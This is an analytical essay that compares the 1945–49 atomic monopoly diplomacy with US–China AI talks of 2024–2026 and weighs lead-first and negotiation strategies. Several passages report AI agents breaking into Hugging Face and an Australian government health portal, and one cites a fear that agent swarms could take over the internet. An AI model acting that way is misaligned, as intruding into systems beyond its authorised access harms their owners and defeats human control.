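Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, which studies early atomic diplomacy for lessons about AI, put the American arsenal at fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949. One risk of negotiating with the Soviets was that they might learn how few bombs there were. The need to hide that number made it hard for the United States to use its arsenal to impress them.

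The United States also needed those bombs for defence, because its soldiers were going home and the forces left in Europe could not have stopped a Soviet invasion. Many American officials counted on the bomb to make up for this, so they had little to spare for bargaining. Time magazine wrote in 1945 that the Russians knew the American and British advantage was shrinking, because voters wanted their armies demobilised and the secret of the bomb would not last. Stalin could expect his position to improve if he waited.

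The bomb was also far too destructive for the disputes Byrnes wanted to settle. A threat by Truman to destroy a Soviet city over the government of Bulgaria was hard to believe, weeks after the two countries had won a war together. Some Americans did favour using force to keep the Soviets from getting the bomb, including the generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay. In 1949 George Eliot, a military analyst, proposed threatening to drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic facilities unless the Soviets accepted international control, but Truman never made that threat.

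Supporters of lead first could fairly object that this was not a decisive lead. The Soviet Union could still have overrun much of Europe, and it could build its own bomb before the United States had enough bombs to defeat it. The monopoly shows that a large lead can be hard to use, but not what would have happened if Truman had been able to disarm the Soviet Union safely. Many officials at the time did not see the difference between a large lead and a decisive one, though, and some called the bomb "the winning weapon".

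Soviet leaders, meanwhile, acted as if they were not afraid. In October 1946 Molotov told the United Nations that the other side might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else", according to Holloway's Wilson Center essay *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. That year Soviet scientists were still struggling to build their first experimental reactor. In 1947 Molotov said the bomb had long ceased to be a secret, and Time reported that Communist officials in the audience took this to mean the Soviet Union had one too. It would not have one for almost two more years. When a rival postures like this, the leading country cannot tell from the rival's behaviour whether it has noticed how far behind it is.

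### Byrnes goes to Moscow

Byrnes came home from London disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic weapon, but still reluctant to negotiate about it. In early November, a week before the British and Canadian prime ministers were due in Washington, he asked Vannevar Bush for a policy. According to OSTI, Bush proposed three stages. First, all countries would open their research laboratories to foreign scientists. Next, they would exchange information about practical uses of atomic energy and set up inspections. Finally, they would agree to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes.

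Byrnes asked what the United States should do with its bombs in the meantime, and Bush and Groves did not have an answer until the next day. They assumed that American factories would keep making the explosive material. Once the talks had gone far enough, Truman could announce that the country would stop building bombs and store the material for use in power plants.

The three leaders adopted the substance of Bush's plan and proposed a United Nations commission to work out the details. Stimson had warned Truman against this approach. He wanted the offer to come from the United States alone, because he thought the "loose debates" of an international conference would not appeal to the Soviets. Byrnes liked the United Nations partly because it spared him from dealing directly with Moscow on matters of substance.

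He still had to ask for Soviet support. The American embassy in Moscow had advised against hurrying and wanted to let the Russians "stew for a while", but Washington initiated another meeting of foreign ministers, which Time's *Mission to Moscow* describes as a new attempt to stop the allies from drifting apart. Stalin had been counting on the other side to move first after London, and Pechatnov says he was right.

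The ministers met in Moscow in December 1945. By the 23rd, Byrnes had accepted a Soviet demand that the new commission report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, instead of to the General Assembly. Molotov then asked that the Council also direct the commission's work. According to the State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting, Conference of Foreign Ministers*, Byrnes replied that this was unnecessary because the commission could only make recommendations. Stalin agreed to the commission's creation before the end of the month, and the General Assembly authorised it in January 1946.

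In October Byrnes had insisted on a decent peace before any talks about the bomb, but by December he was discussing the bomb in the Kremlin without that peace. Zaidi and Dafoe say he changed his approach after he realised that the bomb was not helping him in other negotiations. This counts heavily against his original strategy, since he had every reason to want it to work. But he had not adopted Stimson's strategy. The two governments had agreed to set up a commission to study the problem, and the United States went on making bombs.

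### The order of steps in the Baruch Plan

In June 1946, Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, presented the American proposal to the new commission. The Baruch Plan was far more ambitious than anything Byrnes had discussed in Moscow. It would have given an international authority control of the dangerous parts of atomic energy everywhere, and the United States would eventually have given up its bombs.

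The two governments could not agree on who should go first. Under Baruch's plan, a survey of Soviet resources would come first, international control would then take effect in stages, and the United States would hand over its bombs only at the end. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the process.

Henry Wallace, who was still Truman's Commerce Secretary, made a similar criticism. He compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviets held only two cards, which were American ignorance of how far Soviet scientists had got and of how much uranium and thorium the Soviet Union had. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would show both cards at once, and the Americans would then decide whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since Washington could have stopped after the early stages with valuable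 information and all of its bombs.

That information could also have told American bombers where to aim. Wallace raised this danger with Truman in July 1946.

Five days after Baruch spoke, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order, with disarmament first. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy the ones they had within three months of the treaty taking effect. One committee would organise the exchange of information and another would see that countries kept the agreement, but each country would decide its own penalties for violations. The Americans would therefore have given up their bombs before they could find out whether the Soviets were secretly building some. If the Soviets cheated, they would be the only nuclear power and would also have the larger army in Europe.

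Under either plan, one country would have had to take most of the risk early and trust the other to do its part later. The two could not take equal steps together because they had different things to give up. The Americans had bombs and factories, while the Soviets had little except secrets, which could not be handed over in stages or taken back if the deal failed.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the American and Soviet governments were both negotiating mainly for propaganda. At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

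### The Soviet test

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Byrnes had counted on at least seven years, and Groves on as many as twenty. In 1948 Groves was still comparing Soviet industry with an oxcart and American industry with an automobile. He also believed that the Soviets lacked good uranium and could not quickly learn to use the poor kind. The test surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners.

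Better forecasts were available. Bush and Conant had told Stimson in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. According to The New York Review of Books, many Western scientists also expected the Soviets to be quick, because they had met Soviet physicists before Stalin's repression cut off most contact in the late 1930s. Officials who wanted to use the monopoly had a motive to believe the longer estimates. Anyone who wants to bargain from an American lead in AI has the same motive to believe that China will take a long time to catch up.

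An arms race followed, as Stimson had predicted. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1955. By 1959 the two countries had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

### What Stalin would have done with Stimson's offer

Stimson was therefore right that the monopoly would not win Soviet concessions and that an arms race would follow. He also thought a prompt offer might prevent the race, but the Soviet evidence supports this view much less.

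On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and three weeks before the date on Stimson's memorandum, Stalin signed a decree that put Lavrenty Beria, his secret police chief, in charge of a crash programme to build the bomb. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarising Holloway's book, says that Stalin had not understood the bomb's importance to diplomacy until the Americans used it. Afterwards he told Igor Kurchatov, the programme's leading physicist, to ask for whatever he liked. The war had ruined the Soviet Union, but the historian Vladislav Zubok estimates that its programme cost more than the American one, as Zaidi and Dafoe report.

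Zaidi and Dafoe also draw on Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*. By that account, Stalin was not very frightened of the bomb or of an arms race. He thought he could catch up, or offset the American advantage with larger conventional forces, and he saw scientific exchange as a way to extract American secrets. He also opposed admitting foreign inspectors. Stimson had hoped scientific exchange would build trust, but Stalin would probably have taken the science and kept building his own bomb.

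Soviet spying is harder to interpret. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, was passing its secrets to Moscow, which suggests that Stalin wanted the option of a bomb whatever his allies offered. But his spies also told him that his allies were hiding the project, so an offer in September 1945 would have come after years of secrecy.

1944 might have been a better time to try openness, if it was ever going to work. That year the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviets about the atomic bomb project and begin talks on controlling atomic energy. Neither man took his advice. In 1945 Beria sent Stalin a report on an attempt by Soviet intelligence to get information from Bohr. The Cold War International History Project (1994) published the report.

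Forty years later, Gromyko was sure that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". He added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up American bombs either. Gromyko worked closely with Stalin and Molotov, so his opinion is worth taking seriously, but he never saw how Stalin would respond to Stimson's offer, because Truman never made it.

Stalin's reaction to a different American offer suggests how he might have received one about the bomb. In London, Byrnes unexpectedly proposed a treaty to keep Germany disarmed for 20 to 25 years. Germany had just killed tens of millions of Soviet citizens, and Molotov was interested. But Stalin told him that the Americans had four hidden aims, including distracting the Soviet Union from Japan and weakening its alliances in Europe. Pechatnov sees this as an example of Stalin's talent for imagining the worst possible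 motives. Stalin would probably have suspected a trick in a promise about the bomb too. Stimson could reply that Stalin was suspicious partly because Byrnes was using the bomb as leverage, which may be true, though Stalin had been suspicious of others long before then.

Stimson's offer also lacked inspections. Stalin could have agreed to stop work, continued in secret and tested a bomb in 1949 anyway. If the United States had kept the agreement, it would then have had a handful of impounded bombs instead of an arsenal of more than a hundred.

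A more modest case for an early offer is that Stalin, though hostile, did not want a complete break. During the London conference he agreed to send Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the most famous Soviet general of the war, on a visit to the United States, and he cancelled the trip only after the conference had failed. That autumn he accepted Truman's proposal that American and Soviet troops leave Czechoslovakia at the same time, so he was willing to make a deal when both sides made the same concession at once. A small agreement on the bomb, such as a promise to consult before using it, might have interested him too, and it would have needed no inspectors.

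In November 1946, Stalin approved Molotov's suggestion that the Soviet Union propose permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council. In the Wilson Center essay, Holloway doubts that either man thought an agreement possible or even desirable. One of their scientific advisers had warned that the Soviet position looked weak without some provision for control. By then the Americans had no interest in finding out whether the proposal was serious.

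Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. The idea has some basis, since Stalin was in his sixties and the foreign press was full of rumours that autumn that he was ill or about to retire. If he had died, an American offer might have been waiting for the new leader. But a policy that depended on his death would have needed a lot of luck.

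Stimson's offer probably would not have stopped the Soviet bomb, but it might have reduced some of the suspicion around it. The United States would have given up very little if Truman had only opened talks, and more if he had stopped building bombs. If Stalin was going to build a bomb anyway, no American offer in 1945 could have produced the lasting agreement Stimson wanted, so Byrnes lost less by waiting than Stimson feared.

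### What carries over to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single case and that historians know much more about the American side than the Soviet one. They think better policymaking would not have saved international control in 1946, and that success would have required very different circumstances. Among the ones they suggest is a Soviet Union willing to accept a junior position in the world, which is roughly what advocates of lead first hope to get from China. Another is equality between the two countries in both nuclear and conventional forces, which would have made a balanced bargain easier to find and is closer to the case for talking now. The American monopoly fell between these two situations, because the United States was too far ahead to accept equal terms but still couldn't impose its own.

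The United States had all the atomic bombs in 1945, whereas it now leads China in AI by about six months, and Chinese companies already have strong models. That monopoly won Byrnes almost nothing in London, so a partial lead in AI seems unlikely to give the United States much leverage. The bomb had also destroyed two cities by then. Chinese leaders have seen no comparable demonstration of what an AI lead can do, and they may reasonably doubt that it can do much.

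On the other hand, an AI lead might be easier to use than an atomic monopoly, because small threats are more believable than enormous ones. Truman could only use the bomb to destroy a city, but a government with much better AI could disrupt a rival's ports for an afternoon or read its diplomatic messages. But China could respond in kind with models that are only slightly worse, whereas the Soviets had no atomic bombs to respond with in 1945.

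In 1945 the US government owned the bombs and the factories that made them, so Truman could have carried out much of Stimson's offer by giving orders to his own officials. Private companies now own the best American AI models and most of the computing power behind them. A president who promised China a halt would have to make those companies stop and then convince Chinese officials that they had. Zaidi and Dafoe also think nuclear weapons work is easier to detect from outside than AI development.

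Zaidi and Dafoe identify a further difference that makes second place more dangerous in AI than in nuclear weapons. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and retaliate, more weapons add little, so the Soviet Union could have fewer and still be safe. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful, so a country that accepted second place could not be sure of ever reaching similar safety. China may therefore have more reason to reject a freeze at present levels than the Soviet Union had to reject unequal numbers of missiles.

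The dispute over the order of steps applies almost unchanged to AI. Chinese officials would see a repeat of the Baruch Plan if the United States asked them to declare their chips and admit inspectors while American companies kept training new models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that Moscow rejected Baruch's plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They expect rivals to find any AI proposal unfair if it locks in one country's advantage.

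China's progress makes a fair sequence of steps easier to design than it was in 1946. Both countries now have advanced models, large data centres and secrets about how they train their systems. They could open similar data centres to each other in the same week, or stop similar training runs on the same day, so neither would have to go first. Equal steps would still leave the United States with many more chips, so the two governments would have plenty to argue about. But they would be trading the same kinds of things, as Truman and Stalin did when they withdrew their troops from Czechoslovakia.

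Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post about Baruch's plan and superintelligence, suggests that a single powerful authority over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The later history of nuclear weapons supports this. The International Atomic Energy Agency, created in 1957, was far weaker than the authority Baruch wanted, and both superpowers joined it. But by then both had hydrogen bombs. If superintelligence can give one country a decisive lead, it may be too late for partial measures by the time both have it.

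AI negotiators would also have to work much faster. From June to December 1946, Baruch and Gromyko argued about essentially the same weapon. In six months of AI talks today, Chinese companies would catch up to where American companies started, and American companies would have advanced too, so any agreement would have to cover systems that nobody had built when the talks began.

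## What the US–China AI talks of 2024 to 2026 produced

The American and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024, and their presidents discussed it at three summits in 2026. The United States was ahead in AI throughout, usually by less than a year. The talks are therefore some evidence of what a country with a lead of months can gain by negotiating.

### Geneva and Lima

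Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to the first talks when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television report, says the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and discussed the risks of AI and how the world should govern it. But McGuire and Seth Center remember the Chinese side complaining about export controls and manoeuvring for geopolitical advantage. A Chinese delegate might answer that a country losing access to chips could hardly discuss AI without mentioning the controls. The two countries did not hold a second round while Biden was president.

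Biden and Xi met again in November 2024, in Lima, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in War on the Rocks). According to CCTV News, they also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The nuclear statement was narrow, but both governments put it in writing. The American lead in AI probably had little to do with that statement, since neither country wants a machine to start a nuclear war.

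### Beijing, May 2026

The subject came up again eighteen months later, when Trump visited Beijing. On 14 May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would draw up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) quotes him as saying that such discussions were possible "because we are in the lead". Bessent added that he did not think they would be the same if China were equally far ahead.

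According to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*, he said the government would put "US best practices, US values" into the protocol and then take them to the rest of the world, and he did not describe the protocol as a bargain between equals.

The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed five days later that the two governments would hold a dialogue. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two leading AI powers should work together to promote AI development and improve its governance. That is a much broader subject than keeping models away from criminals. In the reported remarks, he did not mention a lead in AI or non-state actors.

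In April, Bessent put the US lead in AI at only three to six months, though he dismissed the suggestion that China was catching up quickly, the Miami Herald reported. In June, he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026).

### New York and Washington, September 2026

The dialogue began in September. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had described it as the first on AI under the Trump administration. A few days beforehand, Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, 2026).

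He met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York. War on the Rocks reports that the Americans proposed a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive" and described them as part of the two countries' trade consultations.

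Xi arrived in Washington a few days later. After the summit, both governments announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The two texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* prints together, match almost word for word apart from the name of the technology. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. According to Mint, the Chinese foreign ministry's only comment on the American term was that it "respects the US side's wording".

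China's account of the presidents' meeting is more ambitious. It says the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and that AI "must be kept under human control", according to War on the Rocks.

The announcements left out most of what an official would need to know to use the incident channel. The White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it was unclear what each government would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

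It was also unclear whether the channel existed yet. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, told CCTV News that he understood it was already running. But on 19 November Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the governments would settle the details in the coming days. Both accounts could be right if officials had exchanged contact details but not agreed on when to use them. Washington and Moscow had their 1963 hotline working about two months after signing the agreement for it, which they did only months after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

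The governments also disagreed about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether China had accepted the narrower American approach, limited to safety and warnings. He repeated China's view that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called on both countries to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

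China was behind in AI but asked for broader rules, while the United States, which was ahead, wanted to keep the talks narrow. This doesn't mean that China was ready to accept limits on its own AI. Wang did not propose any particular rule, and China can expect more support at the United Nations than in talks with only the United States. But China's request counts slightly against the view that a rival has to fall further behind before it will discuss rules at all.

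### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent previewed the next summit in a speech in New York. He said the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release. He also wanted them to exchange advice on keeping human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his warning that both should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. The texts from September do not mention the exchange on testing that the Americans expected.

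Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account from Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) and Veja, Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. He also said they should manage the differences they could not yet resolve and avoid escalation, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The two sides agreed to write an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", a phrase they had adopted in May.

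Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it would be good to set at least minimal limits on AI. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張's *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (2026). In his speech to the Asia-Pacific summit, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", which Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts with Xi's call for cooperation.

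Bessent gave the most specific account of the agreement in a later interview with CNBC. Rediff quotes him as saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A ship's gun that shoots down an incoming missile on its own would break the first rule, but perhaps not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the principle would work or how anyone would monitor it. The agreement is broader than the nuclear statement of 2024 but weaker, because it is oral and only the American side has described it in these terms.

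Even a clear rule against autonomous weapons would not address some of the danger. CNN reported in September that an American intelligence analyst had used a chatbot that misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. In CCTV News' retelling, American forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer rechecked the report and found the mistake. War on the Rocks, describing what seems to be the same episode, says the false report nearly "started a war" between the United States and China. A rule against autonomous weapons would not have stopped the analyst, because humans were involved throughout and he believed the chatbot.

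The two governments had set a date for the promised November exchange by the time Trump left China. Taiwan's United Daily News reported on 21 November that both had confirmed it for the 27th and were preparing it through their trade consultations, as they had the September round. If they kept to that date, they met the deadline in both September texts.

### What the two governments have not agreed

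The two governments have agreed to talk regularly and to warn each other about incidents, and their presidents apparently share a principle about military decisions. They have not agreed to limit AI training, the number of chips either country can use, or what its AI can do. Neither has to admit inspectors, and neither faces a penalty for breaking its commitments. War on the Rocks concludes that the September agreement would not restrain innovation or change the balance of AI power.

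The two governments have reached more precise agreements on trade and military encounters than on AI. Their 2026 summits also produced a plan for tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, a board to carry it out and an extension of their trade truce to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They also have rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, which their officers reviewed in Shanghai the same week as the Shenzhen summit, Global Times reported. Part of the difference is that AI is newer and harder to measure than a tariff, but the Americans also did not want binding rules on it.

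The incident channel could still become more useful. The hotline of 1963 led to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of 1987, which in 2013 also began to handle warnings about computer networks. In October 2016 President Obama used the link to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election, according to War on the Rocks. But that expansion took half a century, and AI models may be several generations better by the time the incident channel takes on a second function.

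Officials would first have to decide which events to report. In an interview with VOA, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government will not report an attack it ordered, but it can report accidents, and those notices could help the recipient tell an accident from an attack if the recipient believed them.

The United States might have to send most of the notices, because the best-known accidents of 2026 involved American models. These included the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July and another that entered an Australian government health portal. China could learn something from each notice about what the newest American systems can do and where their controls fail. Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel's survival would depend on how well the two governments protect sensitive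 information. The country that is ahead has more of this information to protect, so Washington has a reason to keep the reporting threshold high.

### Chip controls in the same week

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued its rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China was also unhappy about a declaration on AI that the United States had signed with nine other countries. A foreign ministry spokeswoman objected to closed and exclusive groups, Yicai reported.

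None of this stopped the talks. China's account of the summit did not mention chips, and the date for the next AI exchange was still in place five days after the new rule. Bessent saw no contradiction between pressure and talks. According to TechRadar, he also said American laboratories had to preserve their advantage in the same interview where he announced the military principle.

However, the talks may have affected how far the controls went. American media reported that Trump had put off tougher limits on chips. On the day of the new rule, he was asked about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing. He said, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there," according to Head Topics. Bessent himself had complained a week earlier that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict some Nvidia chips.

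Something similar may have happened in May. While the presidents were meeting in Beijing, Reuters reported that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, its second most powerful chip. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC that he knew nothing about the approvals and that the Commerce Department made such decisions. The timing doesn't prove that the United States traded chips for goodwill. Chinese companies bought few H200s, and Bessent spoke in November of a "paucity of orders".

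Still, this is the best evidence from 2026 for the lead-first camp's worry about talks. A president who wants a pleasant summit may delay a chip control without being asked, so nobody had to trade one away in negotiations. The reason to delay also continued from one meeting to the next, with a fourth expected in Miami in December.

### Why China came to the table

Bessent's remark in May has become the main argument that the American lead made the talks possible. AsiaOne takes him to mean that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because it was behind. His words could also mean that Washington felt confident enough to talk because it was ahead, which would not explain why China agreed.

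The size of the US lead doesn't explain Chinese behaviour very well. The lead averaged about seven months in the years around the 2024 Geneva meeting, where Chinese diplomats complained. By Bessent's estimate, it was three to six months when they became more cooperative. If being behind makes China want to talk, it should have been at least as keen in 2024 as it was later.

A better version of his argument is that the American lead had become easier to see. Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, found serious flaws in widely used software. Banks rushed to repair their systems, and officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use the model against the financial system. Chinese officials could now see that an American company had a capability no Chinese company had, and they had good reason to ask how the Americans planned to contain it.

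But Mythos also alarmed people, so it supports equally well the rival explanation that the two governments talked because each had become frightened of the technology. If so, they would have talked even if their models had been equally capable. When China confirmed the dialogue in May, the South China Morning Post (2026) observed that the rapid advance of AI had heightened both countries' concerns about misuse.

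The incidents of that summer, which are often cited in this argument, came too late to explain the decision to talk. The presidents agreed to a dialogue in May, the agent entered the Australian portal in June, and the attack on Hugging Face followed in July. At most, the incidents changed what the talks were about. In May Bessent wanted to keep models away from criminals, while in September he was asking for a channel for reporting models that had misbehaved on their own. The incidents may not explain even that change, because Rudd says the two sides had already agreed on the channel in principle in May.

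Chinese state media and commentators offer a third explanation, according to Asia Times (2026). They say Washington asked for the September talks because it feared it was losing the race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a July conference. This explanation has the same problem with dates. However, the Americans proposed the incident notices in New York, which one would not expect if China had come to the talks out of weakness.

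Each government has an interest in its own version. Bessent needed to reassure Americans who think talking to China is a concession, and Chinese state media prefer to portray America as asking for help. Relations had also improved. The two presidents were meeting every few months and extending a trade truce, and they could announce a dialogue on AI without giving up much. Alarm over Mythos fits the dates best, but better relations alone might have been enough to produce such a modest agreement.

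McGuire is less positive than Bessent about what the lead achieved. He said at a panel that the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can support, VOA reported. China is behind, but close enough to believe that it can catch up, which makes any cooperation harder. He and Bessent could both be right, because a lead of a few months may be enough to bring China into talks that require no concessions, but far too small to make it accept an agreement that would lose it the race.

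China might well have refused any serious limit on AI in 2026, as McGuire would expect, but the talks did not test this because the United States never asked it to accept one. Trump opposed regulation, and Bessent had said in September that the country could not pause. The Americans also showed little interest in finding out which rules Wang Yi had in mind.

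## Plans that combine pressure with an offer

In 2026 the United States kept its chip controls separate from its AI talks with China, and it never said what China would gain by limiting its AI. Three plans published that year would link such pressure to negotiations.

### McGuire's maximum pressure

McGuire wanted Trump to use the Beijing summit in May to create the conditions for a later agreement, not to reach one.

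McGuire would start with a dialogue limited to safety and tell China from the outset that it would not cover export controls. At the same time, the United States would close every route by which Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle American chips, or use American tools to make their own. He expects this to hurt China because he estimates that it will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Serious negotiations would follow once Chinese leaders saw that the gap was wide and growing rapidly, and regarded American AI as a profound threat.

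China would then get limits on American AI, but no chips. McGuire thinks China would value even modest limits. He admits that China would have little leverage by that stage, which makes it hard to see why the United States would accept any.

It is also hard to know when that stage has come. McGuire's two conditions are that Chinese leaders no longer think they can catch up and that they fear reprisal for cheating. No test score measures either belief. A request from Beijing for limits on American AI would prove little, because a country in second place wants the leader limited whether or not it still hopes to catch up, and Wang Yi was already asking for global rules in October. Continued requests for chips would also prove little, since China's economy needs them anyway.

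The terms China accepts for itself, such as foreign inspectors in its data centres, would be better evidence. The United States can learn what China would accept only by making an offer, and it would lose very little if China refused. McGuire's plan would therefore work better if American diplomats kept proposing small mutual limits while the lead grew. Otherwise they could blame every disappointment on the lead still being too small.

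The American lead played a minor role in McGuire's main precedent, the nuclear talks with Moscow. By his account, the talks achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis, then produced a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests within nine months. The United States had been well ahead in nuclear weapons throughout the years of failure. The difference after the crisis was that both governments were badly frightened. McGuire is right that nobody should wait for a disaster, but his example suggests that fear of the weapons, rather than American superiority, led to the agreements.

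McGuire also reports that Chinese military strategists think arms control concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* describes a recent conversation in Beijing in which an American brought up U.S.-Soviet nuclear cooperation. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," a Chinese counterpart replied. McGuire cites the strategists' view as a reason why China distrusts arms control. But it also counts against his remedy, because people who think the Soviet Union was wrong to make concessions may not make their own when they feel weak.

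### Salib and Goldstein's throttle

Salib, a law professor, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein do not expect China ever to accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. In October 2026 they proposed that the United States be ready to threaten China with throttling to get an agreement under which both countries slow down.

Throttling a supply means restricting it in a way that can be tightened or loosened later. For AI, the obvious supply to throttle is computing power, and the licences that the November rule requires for overseas data centres would be a suitable way to do it. The Commerce Department could approve more of them while China kept to an agreed pace, and fewer if it did not. Renting chips suits this purpose better than selling them, because a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a customer the day an agreement collapses, while a chip already in Shanghai keeps working.

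The agreement would leave China second for good if it froze both countries where they are. It could instead set a ceiling that American companies have nearly reached and Chinese companies can still work towards, or a limit on the pace of development that the two governments renegotiate every year. The United States would give up some of its lead in return for time to work on safety. McGuire would probably object that this resembles an option he rejects, letting China catch up and hoping for good faith. But under this agreement China would have to slow down too, and the United States could restrict the supply again if China cheated.

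Chinese leaders would have to believe that the United States would carry out its threat if they refused and relent if they agreed. Recent American policy gives them reasons to doubt both.

In August 2025, the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling advanced AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, down from the 20% Trump first asked for (Bauerle Danzman, 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). In December he also approved sales of the more powerful H200, apparently without getting any concession from China (Phillips-Robins, 2025, *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*). If China can simply buy the chips, it has no reason to slow its AI development in exchange for them.

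China can also retaliate. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* notes that Chinese retaliation made Trump back down in the 2025 trade war. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) describes the H200 decision as a sign that fear of trade disruption is reshaping American strategy.

The November rule makes a threat more believable, but not the promise to relent. GZERO Media describes it as an attempt to calm a public outcry, partly over Nvidia's sales to firms suspected of diverting chips to China. The rule was not tied to any demand on Beijing. GZERO Media also expected Congress to add more export controls to the annual defence bill. A president could not easily trade away controls written into law, so China would take them more seriously, but he also could not easily lift them as a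 reward.

Congress can be slow to repeal a penalty after a country has met its terms. In 1974 it denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. Russia let people leave freely from the early 1990s, and presidents suspended the law's effects, but Congress did not repeal it for Russia until 2012. A law on chips could state in advance exactly what China must do to get relief, and let the president grant it without another vote.

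### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes a plan to slow AI down, with coordination with China as its last and least certain part. He published the essay on 12 September, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He also thinks AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it helps to build its successors, although Epoch AI's index showed no such acceleration up to September.

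First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work in its offices with roughly the same access as employees. They would check how the company trains its models, test the finished ones, and report any incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI soon promised to do the same.

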